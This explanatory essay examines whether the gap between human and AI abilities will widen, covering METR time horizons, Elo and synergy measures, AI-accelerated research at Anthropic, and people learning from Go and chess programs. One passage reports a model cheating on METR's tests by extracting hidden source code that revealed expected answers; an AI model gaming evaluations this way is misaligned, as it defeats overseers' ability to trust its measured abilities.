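# Will the gap between human and AI abilities widen, and can people learn to work with stronger AI in advance?

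## What a capability gap is and how joint work is measured

A capability gap is the difference between how well an AI system and a person can do the same task. Between 2023 and 2026, AI systems overtook human experts on a growing set of well-specified tests, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, while people stayed ahead in other kinds of work. Forecasters disagree about how much further AI systems will pull ahead. If these systems pull far ahead, it matters whether a person can still contribute when working with a stronger AI system, and whether people can learn how before that system exists.

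The worry predates today's AI systems by decades. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) conceded that machines would eventually do most thinking better than people. But he expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

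He argued for partnership because people and computers have different strengths. In 1957 he logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. (He was the only subject and acknowledged that this was a poor sample.) Computers could take over that work, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and step in when something very improbable happened. Machines have since done some of the work he assigned to people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (Ross King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that formed its own hypotheses about yeast genes, then chose and ran experiments to tell them apart.

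Licklider also described an arrangement he refused to call symbiosis, in which human operators mainly do whatever engineers have failed to automate. People in the two arrangements look much the same from outside, but the distinction still matters because someone who is there only to do a task engineers couldn't automate loses the role when they automate it.

Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, looked for ways to raise people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He listed four: artifacts (physical tools, including computers), language, methodology and training. He aimed to improve the whole system of a trained person together with tools, concepts and methods. So he recommended giving people a computer with a display and developing new ways of thinking and working that would help them benefit from it. He doubted that intelligence was what limited most people's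 effectiveness. If he was right, some of the possible improvement depends on training and method, and a better computer alone will not achieve it.

### Three ways to state a gap

The simplest way to measure a capability gap is to give a person and an AI system the same test and subtract one score from the other. If the person scores 70 and the AI scores 85, the gap is 15 points. This works until the AI gets nearly everything right. After that, the measured gap can barely grow, even if the AI becomes much stronger.

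Another way to measure the gap is to compare the lengths of the tasks that people and AI systems can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation non-profit METR, introduced what is now the most common measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

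METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It estimates the length of the other tasks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length. The agent's 50% or 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses that probability.

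The hours measure how hard a task is, and an AI with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in a fraction of that time. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI matches professionals on eight-hour tasks. METR counts only the human attempts that succeeded, so the human times give little information about how often people fail. These times are also longer than they would usually be for someone who already knew the code, because the people METR hires are new to each task.

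For games there is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. It predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Here the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 400 rating points, the exponent is −1, ten to the power of −1 is 0.1, and 1/1.1 is about 0.91, so the stronger player can expect about 91% of the available points. A gap of 200 gives 76%, and a gap of 800 gives 99%. Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players who earned them. The formula applies to opponents, and it doesn't measure whether the weaker player would notice something useful if the two were on the same side.

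These measures can lead to different conclusions from the same results. Suppose a trainee programmer and an AI system both improve over three years. In the first year, the trainee completes half of the tasks that take a professional one hour, and the AI completes half of those that take four hours. Both horizons then double every year. Suppose also the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length, so a one-hour horizon means even odds on a one-hour task and odds of one to two on a two-hour task.

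| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, trainee and AI | 1 h and 4 h | 2 h and 8 h | 4 h and 16 h |
| Difference in hours | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Ratio of task lengths | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Elo gap | 241 | 241 | 241 |
| Score gap on two-hour tasks, in points | 33 | 30 | 22 |
| Score gap on 32-hour tasks, in points | 8 | 14 | 22 |

(The Elo row treats each task as an opponent that the trainee and the AI either beat or lose to. The AI's odds are always four times better, and 400 times the base-ten logarithm of 4 is about 241.)

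The gap widens in hours, holds steady as a ratio and as an Elo difference, and either narrows or widens in test scores, depending on the test. It narrows on two-hour tasks because the AI's score is nearing the maximum, and widens on 32-hour tasks because both sides start near zero and the AI's score rises first. All of these results are correct, but they are useful to different people. A manager deciding which projects to hand to the AI would care about the hours, while a teacher asking whether the trainee is keeping pace would care about the ratio. The claim that "the gap is growing" can't be checked until someone specifies a measure, and whoever picks the test greatly influences the trend.

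### Jagged ability

AI ability varies by task, though the discussion so far has treated it as one quantity. Researchers call it "jagged" because it is far above human ability on some tasks and below it on others, including some that people find easy. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. METR also put the time horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a leading 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

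METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other fields, including self-driving, with data that were often less robust than the original. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. If that pattern holds, AI systems may catch up in a few years on tasks where people are comfortably ahead today, so a person's current lead doesn't prove a lasting advantage.

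Ability is uneven within a single field too. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is easier to work with than a 50% chance of success on every task, because people can learn to expect failures that repeat.

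METR's latest measurements show a contrast between how AI performs on work that a machine can check and on work that needs judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published them on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models that scored philosophical arguments did worse than people. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where software can confirm the success.

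King sees a comparable split in science. He says AI systems already surpass people at searching huge quantities of information, running simulations repeatedly and making formally verified deductions. He thinks human scientists remain better at physical grounding, the tacit side of experiments and telling important questions from merely tractable ones. King builds such machines, and this is his judgment, not a measurement. Still, it is a fair picture of how two partners' strengths might differ.

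The measured size of a gap can also vary widely with the testing setup. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 62.7% with a neutral one. That 37.2-point difference is larger than any score gap in the table above.

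Time horizons also have weaknesses. METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but the strongest models are nearly too capable for it to measure, which makes the results depend more on analysts' choices. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model had cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that the horizon on real work is far shorter than on the benchmark.

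### Measuring a person and an AI together

A capability gap is the difference between how well a person and an AI perform when each works alone. To measure joint work, an experimenter needs three scores on the same task: the person's, the AI's, and the score the two get together. If the person scores 70, the AI 85 and the team 80, the team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

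Augmentation is the team's score minus the person's score alone, here 80 − 70 = 10 points. (Engelbart used the word more broadly.) Synergy is the team's score minus the better member's score alone, here 80 − 85 = −5 points. The person does better with the AI than without it, but the AI does better alone than the team does. Two reports of the same experiment can therefore both be accurate and give opposite impressions, depending on which measure they use.

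Complementarity means that the person and the AI have different strengths or different information. It makes synergy possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the AI gets 85 of 100 test questions right, and the person knows the answers to 9 of the 15 it gets wrong. A team that always chose the right member's answer would score 94. The team in the example scored 80, which could happen if the person corrected 5 of the AI's wrong answers and overruled 10 of its right ones. In that case, the person had useful knowledge but couldn't tell when to use it. If the person had known none of those 15 answers, the team could have scored above 85 only by reaching answers that neither member would have reached alone.

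Augmentation is also a poor guide to whether the person is still needed. If a later AI scores 95 and the team scores 90, augmentation has doubled to 20 points while synergy is still −5. Augmentation can keep rising as the AI gets stronger, even though the AI would do better alone.

Different experiments use different scales to score teams, so researchers doing a meta-analysis often convert the results to a standardised effect size such as Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

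### Three questions that people run together

Whether the gap grows is a question of measurement and forecasting, and the example of the hypothetical trainee shows why the answer has to include the measure used.

The size of the gap alone does not determine whether joint work is still useful. It also depends on whether the person is right on some of the questions the AI gets wrong, and can recognize those cases. An AI that scores 95 out of 100 leaves fewer errors to correct than one that scores 85, but correcting the remaining five may still be valuable if they include the questions that matter most.

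Whether people can learn to work with stronger AI by practicing on today's weaker systems is a separate question from whether the gap will widen. It depends on how people learn and on how much one generation of AI resembles the next. Practice could be worthwhile even if the gap grows tenfold, as long as the habits of checking and questioning carry over, and it could be wasted even if the gap stays the same, because the next system may fail in different places.

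## The case that the gap will keep widening

People who expect the gap to widen argue that AI ability keeps rising because developers are using more computing power, finding better algorithms and getting more help from AI systems in AI research. An unaided person, meanwhile, learns about as fast as people did fifty years ago and still needs years to become a good programmer. So once AI systems have passed people at some kind of work, people don't improve fast enough to stop the gap from growing.

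The claim about people is hard to dispute. There is more doubt about whether AI ability will keep rising at its recent pace, and about how well measurements of that pace reflect ordinary work.

### The measured pace

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could complete only programming tasks that took people about two seconds. The newsletter Understanding AI puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at around three hours, or 5,400 times as long. Forecaster Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives 50% horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

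Horizons above 16 hours are hard to measure because METR has few tasks that long. To estimate a 50% horizon precisely, evaluators need many tasks around that length, including some that the model fails. Cotra also notes that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's November update added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so they deserve less weight than the earlier ones.

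The doubling time depends on the starting year and which tasks are included. Since 2019 it has averaged about seven months. Counting only from 2024, METR got 109 days with its old tasks and 89 days with the ones it adopted in January. METR attributed the steeper overall trend to rescoring. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the results for two early models, both versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raising those for GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%.

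Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. So it is much easier for a model to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in earlier years may have come from crossing this easier range, but the growth since early 2025 did not, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached about 50 minutes by then.

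Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it relies less on METR's choice of tasks. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch's estimate of progress as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4. Both rates are close to METR's recent pace, but the five-point rule comes from the models on METR's chart, which weakens the agreement as evidence.

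A higher score doesn't guarantee a more useful model, either. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195*. A few weeks later, in *AI #197*, he judged that Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he was still mostly using the older Claude Opus 5.5.

More fundamentally, time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, so they can't measure a task that nobody can finish. They can track AI systems as they catch up with people on longer and longer work, but they stop working as a measure at roughly the point where AI pulls ahead. Ordinary test scores have the same limit, except in games, where AI systems can always play each other. So the claim that AI will pull further and further ahead of people is mostly an extrapolation from the years in which it was catching up.

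### Reliability and ordinary work

Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for most jobs. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about an hour and ten minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. If we extend the same curve to 95% success, the horizon falls to about five minutes, though that figure is rough. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

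Part of the tenfold difference may come from errors in the human times. Such errors make the model's success look less dependent on task length, which flattens the fitted curve. For a model that passes most of the suite, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task and 80% at a shorter one. METR estimated in March that correcting the errors might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it couldn't rule out that neither would change. Those corrections would leave a sixfold difference for Opus 4.6.

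This is mainly a reason to expect the gap to widen later. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates, so the 80% horizon follows the 50% horizon with a lag. If it is a tenth as long, it is 3.3 doublings behind, or a little over a year if the horizon doubles every four months. The chart that Naam reproduces shows that Claude Mythos Preview had already reached an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026.

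The tidiness of METR's tasks is a more serious problem. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. Outside METR's suite, a task's length may not be a good guide to its difficulty. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a programming job in the SWE-Lancer benchmark and a model's success rate, although price should roughly track the hours involved.

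Naam puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons that analysts infer from the capabilities index are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

Some of that discrepancy comes from measuring different people's time. METR times newcomers to a particular field, and by the estimate Naam cites, an expert in that field can be up to ten times faster, so an hour on METR's scale might be six minutes of an OpenAI researcher's time. Even if the full factor of ten applies, a threefold or fourfold discrepancy remains, which can reasonably be attributed to the messiness of real work.

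Naam also argues that the horizon on real work is growing far more slowly than forecasters expected. OpenAI's figures only partly support him. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So the agents did better in October on the longer tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long. At a given success rate, task length more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

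Naam's claim is about the 80% level between June and October. Both findings could be right if agents are improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved. If so, the success rates partly reflect the choice of tasks.

The averages combine very different success rates. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 35% of launching them and 25% of writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. The same model can therefore do much less for someone writing that code than for someone monitoring training runs.

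### Two years at the present pace

Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows just under elevenfold. The table applies both rates to two starting points from autumn 2026: the reported working week on METR's tasks, presumably at the usual 50% success rate, and Naam's 16 minutes on OpenAI's research.

| Starting point | Two years later, doubling every seven months | Two years later, doubling every four months |
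|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 431 hours, or 11 working weeks | 2,560 hours, or 64 working weeks |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's research, 80% success) | 2 hours 52 minutes | 17 hours |

The starting point matters much more than the rate here. The two rates end up about six times apart, while the two starting points are 150 times apart. One person might say that AI systems will do year-long projects in late 2028 and another that they will reliably manage two days' work, and the two might agree completely about the pace of progress. (METR's fastest doubling time, 89 days, would multiply either starting point by nearly 300.)

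The pace might not hold. METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because it has seen no sign of slowing. But the first half of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, and if analysts fit an S-curve to only that half, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. So we can't tell from the measurements so far whether growth will level off within the two years.

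### When AI speeds up AI research

The table assumes a constant doubling time. The people most worried about the gap expect the doubling time to shrink, because AI systems now help build their successors. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains this loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). A developer hands much of its coding and experimental work to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next.

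Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months, and each generation makes research 25% faster. If every generation needs the same amount of research, progress keeps accelerating. The waits are 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, and they never total more than five years, however many generations there are. If each generation needs 25% more research than the last, the wait stays at 12 months. If each needs 50% more, the wait grows to 14.4 months and then 17.3, even though AI is still speeding up research.

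The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmarks gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

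METR was confident that the speed-up wasn't caused by faster growth in computing power. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic has set a threshold at a doubling, the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks they have.

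Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify. Infobae reports METR's concern that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current growth look faster by comparison.

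Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leaders. The index partly supports this. If Anthropic had started level with OpenAI and then moved at twice its pace for a year, its public models should now be well ahead, but in November the two companies' best were level. However, OpenAI may have sped up as well, and Anthropic has stronger models that it hasn't released. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on computing power, so its view on that input should carry more weight, but other inputs are harder to rule out from public information.

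Zvi considers another reading, in which Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate never changed. He finds it plausible enough to defend for the public models alone, but the recent internal models make that much harder because they continue the steeper trend.

Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity are limited evidence. In informal Slack polls, some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae, METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals isn't the same as speeding up a company. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

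OpenAI asked its researchers a better question, about what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of six with agents is worth a team of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is still a survey about a hypothetical trade, but the result is similar to METR's estimate.

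There's a simple reason why individual gains shrink at the level of a whole project. Suppose coding takes five days of a ten-day project, and AI makes it ten times faster. The project now takes five and a half days, which is a speed-up of 1.8. Even instant coding could only double the pace. Thomas Kwa makes a related point about the amount of code a company produces: if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, there is a limit to how far faster coding can raise it. (His broader model is a personal view, and he says that others at METR disagree.)

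On these assumptions, faster coding could speed up research about twofold at most. A larger speed-up would require AI to help with the rest of research, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, and people still do most of that. iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers mostly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

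METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae. If that is right, research isn't getting harder fast enough to cancel the gains from AI. But METR has little confidence in its conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Zvi also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

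The gap can widen even without the feedback loop, if a steady doubling every seven months continues after AI systems have passed people. The feedback loop changes how much time people would have to adapt.

### What the forecasts are about

In the past year, forecasts of METR's time horizon have tended to be too low. In January Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March she thought this was much too conservative. If the reported horizon of a working week is right, it is at the top of her range, though the comparison is imperfect because the tasks have changed. Understanding AI assumed a doubling every six or seven months and expected month-long tasks in 2028. From a working week in autumn 2026, two doublings would bring the horizon to a month. At four months per doubling,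 that would happen in summer 2027.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes faster progress. In its fast takeoff, AI systems would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 they would complete tasks that take more than a year. The group has since updated its forecasts. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates task lengths on real research by a factor of more than 100. But Zvi considers METR's finding that the pace of research has doubled to be several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

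AI might speed up research mainly by helping people with many short pieces of work, long before it can complete a month-long project alone. Infobae reports that METR heard roughly this at Anthropic, where research still advances mainly with AI's assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions. If so, the length of the tasks AI can complete alone would be a poor guide to how quickly the technology improves.

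Forecasts of research speed have also been too low. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The top of that range barely reaches the bottom of METR's.

Forecasts for the next year are much less certain, and they concern different events. Zvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In *AI #195* he writes that if trends continue, superintelligent AI researchers, or AI systems capable of all remote work, might or might not arrive within a year. An AI that does all the research at an AI company could still be worse than people at many remote jobs, especially those that require judgment nobody can check automatically. Someone can consistently believe that Anthropic has doubled its pace, that full automation of AI research is a few years off, and that automation of all remote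 work is much further away. These forecasts also assume that developers won't deliberately slow down, although Anthropic's chief executive has asked the industry to do so.

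## The case that the gap may close or stop growing

The gap could stop growing or even close if people become more capable or AI improves more slowly. People might learn from AI systems that are better than they are, or find ways to enhance their brains. Some critics think forecasters are making the wrong comparison, because people have always worked with tools. Developers might also slow AI down on purpose, and more than a thousand of their employees have asked governments to help make that possible.

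### Learning from stronger programs

Board games are the best place to look for evidence of people learning from stronger AI. Programs have been well ahead of people in chess and Go for years, and every move in professional games is recorded. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. By 2017, players had superhuman programs to study with.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. KataGo, a newer superhuman program, chose its own best move in each position and estimated the player's chance of winning after either move. A human move's score is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If KataGo's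 move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

By this measure, professional play hardly improved for 66 years. It improved sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of later programs.

Memorising the programs' moves probably helped Go players in the opening, but they also seem to have learned something more general about what makes a good move. When Shin and colleagues excluded the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the rest showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 improved too. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody in the records has played before, so players can hardly have memorised the best reply. Players also got better at replying to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's best line.

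Players also got better at experimenting. The researchers identified the first move in each game that departed from every earlier recorded game. Before AlphaGo, these new moves scored about 0.6 points lower than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves scored about 0.6 points higher than before and new ones about 1.1 points higher, so new moves became nearly as good as familiar ones. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if a gain of 0.6 points per move simply added up, it would raise a player's chance of winning by 18 percentage points against an opponent who hadn't improved.

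*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi et al., 2022) found a similar improvement in about 750,000 professional moves from 2015 to 2019. Players made fewer and less serious mistakes, and younger players improved more than older ones.

Superhuman programs became available to everyone at about the same time, which is the weakness of the long Go record. With no group of professionals who lacked the programs, it's hard to rule out that something else changed after 2016. Shin's team also leaves open whether the new moves caused the better play or just accompanied it.

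Chess has such a comparison group because of the Cold War. Shops in Western Europe sold chess computers from 1977, while players in the Soviet Union could hardly get one until 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka compared tournament players in the two regions between 1970 and 2000. They give their sample as more than 50,000 players in one place and about 20,000 in another. The two groups developed similarly before 1977. Western players pulled ahead between 1977 and 1989, and the difference faded afterwards.

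On average, access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points. That raises the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. The benefit of training with a machine is probably larger, because the data only show where players lived, so the average includes people who never used one.

The gain was limited to players weaker than the best machine on sale at the time. Players with few chess events nearby gained more, which suggests that the computers replaced human training partners they lacked. Unlike human partners, though, the computers didn't get tired and make careless blunders, so people who trained with them got little practice at punishing blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to the machines were less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunder in games against people.

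### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go and chess players mostly had to work out for themselves why a program's moves were good. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to get at the reasons directly. They searched for chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and then taught some of them to four of the world's best players. Their method had five steps:

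1. **Choose the positions.** They took two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. This picks out things that AlphaZero learned late in its training.

2. **Find a candidate idea.** AlphaZero plans by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it had rejected. After each move, they recorded the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network as a long list of numbers, *z*. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gave the preferred continuation at least as high a score as the rejected one at every step:

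   minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a rejected one. v · z is the sum of the numbers in z, each multiplied by its weight in v. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The remaining weights should represent something that AlphaZero's play favored, such as more active pieces. For something its play avoided, the inequality is reversed.

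3. **Check that another program can learn it.** They collected more positions that illustrated the idea and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the full version's move in fewer than 20% of such positions. They kept the idea if this student then improved on positions it hadn't seen. As a control, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved less. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

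4. **Check that it is new to people.** They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. For each set, they worked out the basic patterns of network activity from which all the others can be built. They kept an idea only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the human ones did. This eliminated another 27.1%, leaving fewer than two in every hundred of the original candidates.

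5. **Teach it to people.** Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four ideas, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four grandmasters (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) improved. The published percentages imply that three of them had 12 puzzles in each round and went from 0 correct answers to 5, from 4 to 7, and from 3 to 5, while the fourth had 16 and went from 6 to 7. Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 46% after.

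In one of the puzzles, the natural move is to bring a bishop out to a good square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further up the board, where Black attacks it with a pawn, and then retreats it to that square. The pawn move weakens the protection around Black's king, though it looks harmless, and in one continuation this makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. The grandmaster missed the idea and called it clever after seeing AlphaZero's analysis, then went from solving none of four puzzles on that theme to solving two of four.

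This is good evidence that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman program knows, but the sample is tiny. No group did both rounds of puzzles without the lesson in between, so easier puzzles or practice could explain some of the improvement. On another idea, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards. The players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Part of AlphaZero's advantage is that it can calculate far more than a person can. Schut and colleagues accept that this capacity can't be passed on, but they think people can still learn ideas that AlphaZero found by using it.

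The main objection to relying on this kind of learning is that people improved while the programs stayed far ahead. Shin's team could use KataGo to grade professionals' moves because it was much better than they were. In chess, access to computers raised the average player's rating by about 11 points, while the best machines on sale gained hundreds of points over the same period, going from amateur strength to beyond grandmaster strength. A student who learns from a stronger program moves towards its current level, but has to improve faster than the program does to close the gap.

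The gap is more likely to stop growing in tasks that have a maximum. Nobody can play better than perfect chess, so a program that gets close to perfection can't pull much further ahead, while people can keep learning from it. But few jobs have a clear maximum, and few have anything like KataGo to score each decision. Doctors or managers who wanted to learn from a stronger AI would often wait years to find out whether its advice was right, if they found out at all.

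### Enhancing human cognition

If people learn too slowly, biology or hardware might help them think better. The technology closest to everyday use is the brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain and turns them into words or commands. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses*, decoded sentences that people with severe paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in January 2026 that it had 21 trial participants.

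These devices restore abilities that people lost to illness or injury. So far there's no good evidence that they make healthy people reason better. The best argument that they eventually could is that typing and talking are slow, and a direct connection would let people exchange information with computers much faster. But Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human thought and behaviour run at only about 10 bits per second, whether someone is typing, playing a video game or solving a puzzle. If they're right, a faster connection would be idle most of the time, because people couldn't think of things to send quickly enough to use it.

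Genetic selection targets intelligence directly. Parents who use IVF can already choose between embryos using genetic scores that weakly predict IQ. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Herasight, an American company that launched publicly in 2025, claims larger gains from better predictors.

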